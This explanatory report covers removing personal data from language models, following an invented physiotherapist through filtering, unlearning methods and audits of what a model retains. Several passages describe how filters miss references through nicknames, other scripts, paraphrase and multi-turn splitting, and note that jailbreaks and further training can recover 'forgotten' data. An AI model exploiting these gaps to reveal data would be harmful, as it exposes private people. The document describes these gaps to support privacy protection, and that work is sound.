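A rule that blocks only answers containing both her name and her old street would work better, because it would still allow answers about her profession, her clinic and almost all of her namesakes. The false conviction is harder to filter. A rule against answers that link "Paola Ferri" with insurance fraud would also block an accurate report if a court had convicted another woman of that name. To block only the false claim, the filter would have to determine which woman the answer is about, and the model may have produced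 that claim by confusing the two women.

Shared names can also prevent a requester from getting any block. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that OpenAI does not correct or block information unless it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the requester, which will often be impossible. OpenAI provided no figures on how many requests fail for this reason. The policy protects namesakes, but it gives people with rare names a better chance of being helped than people with common ones. Reuben Binns, a professor at Oxford who studies computing and AI, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs ways to make shared names unique.

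### What exact matching misses

A blocklist that wrongly blocks the requester's namesakes can still miss references to the requester. If the invented provider blocks the exact string "Paola Ferri", the chatbot might still write about "Dr Ferri", "P. Ferri" or a nickname. In Japanese or Russian, it would usually write her name in another script. It might also describe her, without using her name, as the physiotherapist who runs a particular clinic in Bologna, and every patient there would recognise her.

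The claim can also be worded in many ways. "Convicted of insurance fraud" could become "found guilty of cheating an insurer" or, in Italian, *condannata per truffa assicurativa*. With five versions of her name, eight ways of describing the conviction and 20 languages, the provider would need 800 combinations to cover one false claim, and would probably still miss some wordings. Adding shorter strings, such as the surname alone, would catch more of them but also block outputs about more people called Ferri.

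Even an ordinary conversation can separate the name from the fact. A patient might ask who Paola Ferri is and then whether she has ever been in trouble with the law. The second answer could begin, "Yes, in 2016 she was convicted", with no name for the filter to find. To catch this, a filter has to check the whole conversation and identify who "she" is. A second model does this much better than a list, but it costs more and can misidentify people.

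Accidental misses of this kind matter because most people who ask about a physiotherapist are not trying to defeat a filter. People who do try can often get around it. CNIL recommends filtering only if the provider shows that the measure is effective and robust, by which CNIL means that nobody can get around it. Few filters could meet that standard if regulators applied it literally.

### Downloaded models and the list itself

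A filter protects people only in the services that use it. The names that made ChatGPT stop responding in 2024 worked normally through OpenAI's API, so a company could have built a chatbot on the same model that answered questions about Brian Hood. The protection is even weaker for models that people can download, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out or switch it off.

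CNIL says that a model's provider should give those who deploy it the means to apply such measures. The provider can simply distribute a detector, but with a blocklist, every company that runs the model needs a copy and an update whenever someone else objects.

A blocklist is a store of personal data. To keep the fictional Paola Ferri's address and conviction out of a chatbot's answers, the provider may have to record her name, her old street and the accusation of fraud in one place. If the list leaked, it would expose the information she wanted to suppress. The provider could store a scrambled code for each name instead, but anyone who had the codes and the scrambling method could scramble the names in a telephone directory and look for matches.

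CNIL therefore says providers must keep such lists secure. It also warns that a filter can reveal who has objected by changing the pattern of a model's answers, and says providers should assess this risk.

### General rules and the case for filtering

CNIL prefers general rules to a list of objectors. To apply such rules, it suggests using named entity recognition to find personal data in answers and replace it with pseudonyms, if the system is not meant to produce such data. A rule against giving out private home addresses would cover the invented Paola Ferri without listing her name. It would also protect the 399 other people who share her name and people who have never heard of the chatbot, and there would be no list of objectors to leak.

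General rules fit some services better than others. An insurance company's chatbot that explains policies has little reason to name anyone, so its provider can mask every name it finds. A general-purpose chatbot has to answer questions about politicians, authors and scientists, so it needs a rule that distinguishes a minister's office address from her home address, and a reported conviction from an invented one. For the false fraud claim, the provider could block all criminal allegations against private people, though a patient might then not learn of a real conviction. Otherwise it needs an entry for the claim, perhaps as one of the more elaborate rules that providers can build for long series of requests.

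OpenAI's alternative, training the model to refuse requests for private information, also has limits. The company told the Canadian regulators that, in its own tests, GPT-3.5 blocked such information 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so every time, but it supplied no evidence to corroborate this. It also had no measure of whether the models would disclose opinions or rumours about people. An output filter could act as a second check when the model fails to refuse.

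Filters still have advantages. The provider can block a false accusation of a crime within hours, which matters because the accusation may be doing harm every day. It can also quickly lift a block it made by mistake, as OpenAI did with "David Mayer" about a week after users started asking about it. And because a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, blocking one woman's old address does not make the model worse at unrelated tasks such as translating a recipe.

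In the invented case of Paola Ferri, a sensible provider would combine several measures, such as a general rule for private addresses, a narrow rule to catch answers that link her name with the false conviction, and a second model that checks conversations mentioning her or her clinic. These would probably stop most of the answers her patients might see. They would not protect her from another company's chatbot that runs the same weights without those filters.

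## How can the model itself be made to forget one person?

The standard for forgetting a person is a model retrained from the beginning without any text about them. For example, the retrained model's weights could not hold anything from the old web page of Paola Ferri, an invented person, because the page was not used in training. Techniques that need less computation all aim to reach or imitate this result.

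Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same text produce different models, and there is no single correct model "without her data". Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that training on the data and then unlearning it produce each possible model with the same probability as never training on it. This standard is called *exact unlearning*. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model can give the same answers as a retrained one to a finite list of questions without meeting this standard.

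A provider can't simply subtract the page's effect from the finished weights, because the page also affected how every later page changed them. The only dependable way to remove the page's full effect is to repeat the rest of training without it.

In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a 2024 report for the European Data Protection Board, Shrishak considers deleting the data and retraining the model an effective way to implement the rights to rectification and erasure. This works well for small models, but large ones may need a cheaper alternative.

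### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The provider divides the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. During training, it adds each shard's data slice by slice and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. The system then combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote.

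If the invented physiotherapist's old page is in slice 31 of shard 7, the other 19 models were not trained on it, so they can stay as they are. The provider goes back to the copy of model 7 saved before slice 31, removes the page, and retrains from there. This takes at most about a twentieth of the original work.

In practice the savings were smaller, because several requests arrived together. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model that had already learned a related task cut this loss to about two points.

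The advantage of sharding disappears once requests outnumber the shards by about three to one. The hypothetical provider with 500 requests a month would average 25 for each of its 20 shards, so it would have to retrain all 20 models every month. Shrishak suggests putting the data most likely to draw requests into the same shard. That is feasible for a hospital's patient records, but much harder for web pages, where a private person's name can appear almost anywhere.

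Developers rarely build large language models this way. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on SISA-style methods for language models mostly concerns further training of a finished base model, because the initial training is so complex and uses so much data. Keeping many copies of a large model is also expensive. A model trained on only a twentieth of the text would probably be worse at most things, and the service would need to run all 20 models to choose each word. Some researchers instead freeze the base model and apply SISA to small added modules. This makes it easy to delete the data that trained a module, but it doesn't remove an address that the base model memorised. SISA also can't help with models trained in the ordinary way.

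### Replaying a logged training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) instead proposes recording a training run so precisely that a provider can repeat it with selected examples left out. This method keeps the ordinary single model, but the provider has to prepare for deletion before training starts.

The software processes training text in small batches. For each batch, it writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move), the update number, and error-detection codes. A separate file lists the examples in each batch, in order. The software also periodically saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights and of the optimiser's state (the running averages that influence later updates).

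When someone asks for deletion, the provider makes a new copy of the training data without that person's examples. It finds the first update that used one of them, loads the last checkpoint before that update, and replays the rest of the run with the same seeds, learning rates and order. The software replaces each deleted example with dummy text that has no effect on the weights, so the other examples stay in their original places.

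The final model matches, bit for bit, the model from a separate run in which the deleted examples contributed nothing. Abdullah X confirmed this for three models. With a random 5 per cent of the examples deleted, all 2,775,208,960 weights of Pythia 2.8B matched, as did the optimiser's state. The result also held for Pythia 160M, and for Llama 3.2 1B after the deletion of 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. The weights differed if the software instead closed the gaps by packing the remaining examples together. Both methods are legitimate versions of training without the data, so a provider that promises exact deletion needs to say which one it means.

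The log itself takes up little space. For Pythia 2.8B it came to about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint. Time is the real cost. The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183, because the deleted examples were scattered and one of them appeared near the very start. If *m* examples fall at random points in a run, the provider can expect to replay about this share of it:

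m / (m + 1)

The share of training that must be repeated is half for one example and about 95 per cent for 20. If 20 copies of the invented physiotherapist's page were scattered through the training data, the provider would have to repeat almost the whole run. Deletion takes less computation when the data all came late in training. In one test with Pythia 160M, retraining could skip the first 59 per cent of the run.

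These experiments used a single graphics processor each, whereas the largest models train on many thousands. They also began from models that other people had trained, and logged only the additional training. The guarantee therefore covers only the added data, not what the model had memorised before. A provider that did not keep such a log can't reconstruct it afterwards, which rules out the method for almost every chatbot now in service.

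### Choosing what to forget and what to keep

The remaining option for a finished model is *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing weights to imitate the result of retraining, without guaranteeing a match. The provider starts with a *forget set* of text examples whose effect it wants to remove and a *retain set* of examples on which the model should stay as it was.

A request about a person doesn't come with a forget set, so the provider has to make one. Qiu and colleagues explain that researchers usually write questions and answers about the person. For the fictional Paola Ferri, the set might contain the old web page and several versions of "Where did Paola Ferri live before 2019?", each with the address as the answer. Varying the wording matters because the provider wants to remove the fact, not just one sentence that expresses it.

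The retain set might include questions about other physiotherapists, other people called Ferri, and streets in Bologna, as well as ordinary text on unrelated subjects. *SoK* reports that models lose less of their general ability when sentences in the retain and forget sets have the same grammatical structure. If the forget set contains "Where did Paola Ferri live?", the training also makes the model less likely to produce the harmless words "Where did" and "live". A similar question about someone else in the retain set makes those words more likely again. Some methods avoid this problem by identifying the sensitive words, here the street and house number, and making only those less likely.

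Most methods then minimise a total of this form:

total loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The number λ sets how much weight the provider gives to preserving everything else. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget term. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which is meant to reverse what training did.

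This loss, however, has no maximum. At a probability of 0.0001 it is 9.2, and it keeps growing as *p* approaches zero. The software therefore keeps changing the weights as strongly as before, long after the model has stopped producing the address. Those weights also help the model write recipes, and before long it may produce gibberish in answer to any question.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They studied it in Llama-2-7B-chat using TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. When the model had to forget two of these authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model after only six updates, then quickly got much worse. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but the right moment to stop varied between cases without a clear pattern.

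More recent models can collapse too. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report that Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 all scored zero for general ability after gradient ascent on 20 of the authors. The score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. But in a test on real emails, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, found that gradient ascent hardly affected the abilities of Llama-3.2-3B. They had chosen the training settings to preserve those abilities, which suggests that a careful provider can avoid collapse.

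A retain term helps, but it can also preserve the information the provider wants to remove. One kind continues ordinary training on the retain set. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison, this kept Llama 3's ability score at 0.59, close to the original 0.62, but the model was still far from matching the retrained one on the forgotten authors. Another kind penalises any change in the probabilities the model gives to words in the retain set. Chen and colleagues found that with this penalty, gradient ascent removed hardly any of the targeted email addresses and other details.

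Gradient ascent is meant to remove knowledge, but there is no proof that it does. *SoK* describes an experiment that compared a model's internal activity on three groups of fictitious authors: those it had unlearned, those it had kept, and those it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the unlearned authors, its activity on them should have resembled its activity on the authors it had never seen. Instead, it formed a separate cluster, far from both other groups. When the researchers put a question about an unlearned author next to an ordinary question, the model got worse at the ordinary one too. Training seems to have turned the unlearned names into a trigger for bad answers.

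### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to weaken the push as forgetting proceeds. It adapts a method for training on human preferences, in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the text to forget. Its loss on one example is

loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (p/q)^β)

Here *p* is the probability the current model gives the text, *q* is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting the provider chooses. The loss falls towards zero as *p* does and can't go below zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit.

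The effect is clearer from the size of each update. NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the change by

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

Suppose the original model gave the fictional Paola Ferri's old address a probability of 0.5. At the start, *p* equals *q*, so the weight is 1 and NPO makes the same size update as gradient ascent. The table shows what happens as the address becomes less likely.

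| Current probability *p* | *p* as a share of *q* | Weight if β = 0.1 | Weight if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.0005 | 1/1,000 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

With β at 1, the push has almost vanished by the time the address is a thousand times less likely than before, so the software stops damaging other abilities to suppress a fact that already rarely appears. With β at 0.1, two-thirds of the push remains at that point. The closer β gets to zero, the more NPO behaves like gradient ascent. A provider therefore has to choose between a higher β, which may stop too soon, and a lower one, which may do more harm.

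In a simplified mathematical model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting values in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that made the model meaningfully forget 20 of the 200 authors while largely preserving its other abilities. Strengthening the retain term improved both forgetting and general ability up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the normal form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. Strengthening it further made forgetting worse.

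NPO did less well in Lizzo and Heck's later tests, which used the same number of authors. It reduced Llama 3's ability score from 0.62 to 0.23 and still missed their threshold for forgetting. Only UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck had developed themselves, passed, and Llama 3 kept a score of 0.60. UNLEARN looks for the directions in the weights that matter most for the unwanted facts, separates them from directions used for other tasks, and removes them.

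Like gradient ascent, NPO is meant to remove information, but its loss only requires the text to become unlikely, which a model can achieve by producing something else. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained with NPO and a retain term tended to answer questions about the forgotten authors with fluent, incorrect sentences. Similarly, the chatbot might replace the invented physiotherapist's old address with a street where she has never lived.

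### Steering, refusing and editing

Other methods leave the output probabilities alone and work inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, text from the forget set produces a fixed random list instead of a meaningful one. Its loss is

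loss = |h(forget text) − c·u|² + α × |h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)|²

Here *h* is the current representation, *h₀* is the original model's representation, *u* is a random direction, *c* sets its length, and α sets the strength of the retain term. When a question mentions the fictional Paola Ferri, later layers receive noise and have little information for reconstructing her address. *SoK* counts RMU among the methods meant to suppress knowledge, since it disrupts retrieval of the fact and is not designed to undo the training that stored it.

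RMU was first known for making models worse at answering questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. In those tests, Zephyr-7B largely kept its score on a broad exam of general knowledge, according to Xu and colleagues. How well a model keeps its other knowledge depends on the retain set, because the second half of the loss protects only the kinds of text in that set.

Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer questions in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know". Another version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer the refusal to the original answer. Both are suppression, because they teach the model a new response without targeting the old fact. The refusals can also spread to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way sometimes answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

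Fact editing replaces one fact with another. A typical method identifies the layers that matter most when the model completes a sentence such as "Max Schrems was born on", then changes some of their weights so that a chosen date follows. This could suit someone like Schrems, since the provider could insert the right date of birth. It suits the invented physiotherapist less well, because she doesn't want the chatbot to give a different address instead. Qiu and colleagues also point out that editing, unlike unlearning, needs a new fact.

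Changing a model's output about a fact also doesn't prove that the old version is gone. Xu and colleagues argue that an edit counts as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains of the earlier association. It isn't clear that facts are stored in specific parts of a model. *SoK* describes experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of the weights worked just as well for unlearning as changing regions selected for their link to the target.

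Task arithmetic, a related kind of editing, aims to remove everything in a forget set at once. The provider trains a copy of the model on the forget set, calculates how each weight changed, and subtracts a multiple of those changes from the original model.

### How much is left in the weights

Chen and colleagues compared 19 variants of these methods on personal data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on staff emails from Enron, an American energy company. A regulator had made the emails public. They tested the model by asking for a named person's private details, such as an email address. They also trained a second model on the news articles alone, as the standard for perfect forgetting.

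The table gives some results for a forget set containing a fifth of the private details. The first column shows how often the model gave a detail from the forget set when asked directly, and the second shows how often it did so after the researchers had trained it a little further. The last column shows the model's score on questions about the news articles.

| Model or method | Details given when asked | After further training | News score |
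|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| DPO with refusals | 0% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.9% | 66.1% | 26.5 |

The second column better shows whether the information has gone. In the retrained model, a little further training brought back 13 per cent of the details. It should have brought back about as many after any method that had removed them from the weights, but after gradient ascent or NPO it brought back more than half. Both methods are meant to remove the details, but they made the model stop giving them without removing most of them.

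RMU came closest to the retrained model, although it is designed only to suppress information. But it also reduced the model's news score by more than two-thirds. The model's score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only from 52.6 to 50.5, so a provider that checked only the exam might have missed the damage and released the model.

Refusal training did badly in both versions. With DPO, the model gave none of the details when asked directly, but it also lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news. Further training restored the details. Simple "I don't know" training left the model slightly more likely to disclose them than before. Training it to give random wrong answers could be even worse, with one variant raising the disclosure rate to 41 per cent.

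The comparison with the retrained model is not exact, because further training lasted longer for gradient ascent, RMU and DPO than for the other methods. This probably made those three look a little worse than they are. Results also depend on the data. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 424 questions about fictitious authors' birthplaces and dates of birth, "I don't know" training stopped all direct disclosure, but further training brought back 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 2 per cent in a retrained model.

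According to Chen and colleagues, the problem arises because most methods mainly alter the last layers, which turn internal representations into words, and leave the middle layers largely unchanged. When the researchers forced changes at several depths, further training recovered 30 per cent of the Enron details, and the model kept more of its abilities than with RMU. That recovery rate is clearly better than NPO's but still more than twice the retrained model's.

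Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 400 invented people. They trained a model on each person's year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, then tested five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. After one of these methods, the model mostly produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, yet auditors with access to the weights could recover nearly all the postcodes it had supposedly forgotten. The postcodes were still in the model, though the method hid them well from an ordinary user, which may be all that a patient's question requires.

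### Why a person is hard to forget

In all these experiments, the researchers knew exactly which facts to remove, because they had put them into the model themselves by fine-tuning. A provider dealing with a real request has to find the facts first. Chen and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every piece of private information in a web-sized collection, because it is scattered among other text. The address of the invented Paola Ferri might appear on an old clinic page, in the minutes of a residents' meeting and in a copied telephone directory that gives only her initial. If the provider misses the directory, the model still has a source for the address. Lizzo and Heck also warn that a model may store facts from its initial training differently from those it learns in fine-tuning, so results for fictitious authors may not carry over to real people.

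The information can be spread out inside the model too. Many large models now divide their weights into groups called "experts", and only a few experts process any given word. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shows that in the DeepSeek and Qwen models, text from the forget set activates several experts, so changing one is not enough. Those experts may also process little of a general retain set, which then does little to protect them.

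Forgetting in one language may not carry over to another. Lizzo and Heck used UNLEARN to make Llama 3 forget fictitious authors in English. The model then passed their test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian, but failed it when they asked the same questions in Hindi script. The model seems to store part of a fact in a form shared across languages and part in a form specific to one language. A provider that tests only in Italian might therefore miss an answer that a Hindi speaker would get.

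Facts about one person are tied to facts about others. For example, a physiotherapist's brother might have a wedding page that mentions the house where they both lived, and the clinic that employs the physiotherapist might publish its own history. If the provider leaves these texts in the retain set, they continue to reinforce the information it is trying to remove. If it puts them in the forget set, the model loses information about people who never objected. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues consider forgetting a person much harder than forgetting a particular text.

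Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about certain details. One person's insurance number can't be worked out from another's, or from a date of birth, so removing it shouldn't disturb much else. Chen and colleagues agree that such details have few logical connections, but found that training had connected them anyway. Gradient ascent on a fifth of the Enron details suppressed the other four-fifths almost as well. The effect was strongest for details that would push the weights in similar directions during training (a correlation of 0.73), and was unrelated to who had emailed whom. Some of it may reflect the identical wording of the questions. Even so, a provider can't assume that a list of someone's relatives and colleagues will show whose information a removal might affect.

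Finally, a model can sometimes infer a fact from what remains. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested unlearning on models that handle both images and text, using profiles of 60 people. After unlearning, at least one way of asking still recovered a person's gender in every case and nationality in 83 per cent, but an address in only 32 per cent and an ID number in 31 per cent. Many people in the profiles shared a nationality, so other people's data kept that answer likely, whereas each address was unique. Most profiles listed "none" under medication, and the tests recovered that answer 99 per cent of the time. So a correct guess doesn't always mean the model still holds something about the individual. The same may be true of some Enron addresses that the retrained model produced, since company email addresses usually follow a pattern.

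This suggests that the invented physiotherapist's house number could be removed fairly well, since little else in the data would reveal it. Her city and profession may be harder to remove, because a model could guess them from the name of her clinic. The question "Who used to live at this address?" may also need separate treatment, because *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* found that a model can still link a detail back to a person after it stops giving that detail when asked about the person.

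### When there is no text to forget

The false fraud conviction is a more basic problem because it came from no document. The provider has no training data to put in a forget set, and even a perfect replay of the training run would produce the same model, with the same false story. Xu and colleagues note that a request may concern information with no identifiable training records, so the provider has to define what the model should forget and decide what counts as success.

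If the model confused the invented physiotherapist with a convicted woman of the same name, deleting the accurate report about that woman might stop the false claim, but it would also remove true and possibly important information.

The provider can instead build a forget set from the model's own false answers. Gradient ascent and NPO need only a piece of text and its probability, so they work the same way whether or not the text appeared in training. But lowering the probability of one false statement raises that of others. Suppose that after "In 2016 Paola Ferri was convicted of", the model gives "insurance fraud" a probability of 0.6, "tax evasion" 0.2, and all other crimes together 0.2. If unlearning reduces the first to zero and the others grow in proportion, "tax evasion" rises to 0.5, and the model still completes the sentence with an invented crime. The provider would do better to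 make the words "was convicted" unlikely after her name, and to test what the model writes in their place.

Refusal training makes more sense here than for the address. The main objection to it is that the original data stays in the weights, but in this case the weights may contain no record of a conviction. Training the model to answer that it has no reliable information about her would deal with the question her patient asked. A differently worded question might still bring the story back, because the model would keep its general tendency to fill gaps with something plausible.

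An edit could go further and make the model state that she has no convictions. The provider would have to be sure that this was true, and would be training the model to mention a private person and criminal convictions in the same sentence. In 2024, Shrishak judged research on limiting the personal data that generative models produce to be much less mature than research on unlearning, which was itself still young. The experiments from 2026 described here all started from facts that researchers had deliberately taught a model, so none measured how well any method removes a false claim that a model made up.

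## How can anyone tell what a model holds about a person, and whether it is gone?

A provider has to test what a model holds about a person before removing anything, then repeat the same tests afterwards. The first round shows what there is to remove and gives a baseline for the second. If 60 of 200 prompts produced the person's address before the removal and none do afterwards, the removal has had some effect. Finding no address afterwards is no evidence that the removal worked unless some of the prompts produced it before.

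In both rounds, a correct answer may be a guess. A model trained on no pages about the invented Paola Ferri would probably still describe her as a woman who speaks Italian and lives in Italy, because her name suggests it.

### Telling a stored fact from a guess

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tried to separate the two by measuring probabilities instead of asking the model questions. The method calculates the probability the model assigns to a sentence about a person, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", then repeats the calculation with other professions and other names.

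The sentences come from WikiMem, a dataset that Staufer built from the public database Wikidata. It covers 243 kinds of fact, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions, and contains 5,650 sentence templates. Each kind of fact comes with 100 values taken from other people, which compete with the true one. The score for each value is

score = [L(generic) − L(name)] − α × [L(generic) − L(similar names)]

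Here L is the model's total loss on the sentence, so a lower L means a more probable sentence. The generic version begins "This person's", and the similar names are scrambled spellings such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. The first bracket is meant to correct for values that are common for anybody, and the second for values that the look or sound of a name suggests. Staufer set α to 1. At that setting the generic terms cancel out, leaving

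score = L(similar names) − L(name)

Suppose the fictional Paola Ferri used to live in Via Esempio ("Example Street"). The model gives that street a probability of 0.02 after her name and 0.001 after each scrambled version of her name, so the score is ln(0.02/0.001), or about 3.0. It gives "Bologna" a probability of 0.3 after her name and 0.25 after the scrambled versions, for a score of about 0.18. The street is therefore much better evidence that the model holds something about her, even though Bologna is the more likely answer.

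Staufer counts a fact as memorised if a true value ranks first. With one true value and 100 competitors, that would happen by luck about once in 101 tries. Staufer tests each fact in 11 wordings to make a lucky result less likely, although similar wordings are not independent evidence.

The experiment tested 15 models on the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people with Wikidata entries, half of them well known and half less so. Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 per cent of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4 per cent of those about the lesser-known people. The much larger Mistral-Small-24B had memorised 19.4 and 6.9 per cent respectively. For 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, it had memorised none of the five facts. Staufer suspects that Mistral-Small's developers filtered or deduplicated the training data.

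These rates depend heavily on how one counts. Staufer counted a fact only if it passed in every wording. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rose above 80 per cent. This lenient count seems closer to what a requester cares about, since a single wording can reveal her address. Staufer suggests that it may also be closer to the legal test of whether someone could reasonably retrieve the data. But a model is more likely to pass it by luck. If the 11 wordings were independent, a model with no information would still pass about 10 per cent of the time.

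The method has other limits. Adding true facts about the person to the sentence lowered the rates in every model, although earlier researchers had found that such context helps to extract data. Someone also has to supply the value to test. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, and the invented physiotherapist would not have one.

### What happens with ordinary names

Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method for people with no public profile in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* Commercial chatbot services usually don't let outsiders measure the probability of a sentence of their choice, so the tool, LMP2, gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks it to complete the last word. LMP2 tries the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random letter pairs, in up to five wordings, and works out which completions dominate.

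To check their tool, Staufer and Morehouse ran 100 famous names and 100 made-up ones through eight models. The answers converged on one value more often for the famous names, which suggests that the tool picks up real associations. But convergence did not guarantee accuracy, since many models kept giving "+1" as a phone number and "ambidextrous" for handedness.

Then 303 residents of 19 EU countries tested GPT-4o on their own names, each choosing three of 50 features for it to guess. Its top guess was right 45 per cent of the time overall, and at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 of the features. The table gives some of the results.

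| Feature | People who chose it | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The features at the top have few possible values and can often be guessed from a name. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4 per cent among those who thought it did not. Guessing the most common value can't explain all of the accuracy, because GPT-4o also did fairly well on people with blue eyes. The prompts always included the first two letters of the right answer, which may have helped.

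A random guess at a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 83 per cent of famous people's birthdays right, so they almost certainly learned them in training. GPT-4o got almost none right for ordinary people. An old house number is also hard to guess, so if a model gave the right one for the fictional Paola Ferri, that would be much stronger evidence of memorisation than if it correctly gave her native language.

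The results offer only limited reassurance about phone numbers, because just four people tested theirs. In a separate survey, people worried most about phone numbers, homes and medical conditions. Participants considered only 4 per cent of the outputs privacy violations, but 72 per cent wanted models to erase or correct data about them.

Both studies scored models on true facts, so a model that falsely said someone had a conviction would only have been marked wrong. For the invented physiotherapist, that false claim is the main harm. A provider could add "insurance fraud" to the list of possible convictions and check how high the model ranks it after her name, but only because she had told the provider what to look for.

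An audit like this can show that a model produces a claim, but not why. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that the output looks the same whether the model memorised a record, inferred a trait from context, combined clues or relied on population averages. More context doesn't necessarily help, since adding "from Stuttgart" to a common name may pick out the right person but may also steer the model towards a stereotype of people from Stuttgart.

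### Choosing the prompts

To find out what a model holds about a person, CNIL advises developers to keep a list of test prompts and to ask requesters for any prompts that revealed their data. If the developer still has the training data, CNIL suggests searching it for the person first, then testing whether the model memorised what the search found. If the developer no longer has the training data, the kinds of data it used can indicate what to test for. The requester can help by asking the model to complete a passage about herself from the training data or a public website. If the tests are inconclusive, CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised her data.

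For the invented Paola Ferri, the list might start with "Where did Paola Ferri live before 2019?" and several paraphrases. It should also include translations and the reverse question of who used to live at the address. A completion prompt would give the model the opening of her old web page and stop just before the street. The provider should run every prompt twice, first with web search off and then with it on.

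After the removal, the provider needs to test the model with new wordings as well as the first list of questions. If it used that list for unlearning, the model may have learned only to avoid those questions. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", reports that paraphrases, other languages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) often recover supposedly forgotten content.

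Many researchers score the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. This can rank a wrong answer above one that reveals the personal information. If the reference answer about the fictional requester is "Paola Ferri lived at Via Esempio 12", the wrong answer "Paola Ferri lived at Via Prova 40" shares five of its seven words and scores 0.71. "It was number 12, Via Esempio" reveals the full address but scores only 0.31. For a single person, it is safer to search the answers for the street and house number and have someone read them.

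### Membership inference

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probability, and so lower loss, to text they trained on than to similar new text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text the model didn't train on. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

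The test can work well on facts that researchers have recently trained into a model. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the details of 5,000 invented people, in four passes over the data. The test's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.56 for the model without that training. If unlearning lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.56, that would be some evidence of removal.

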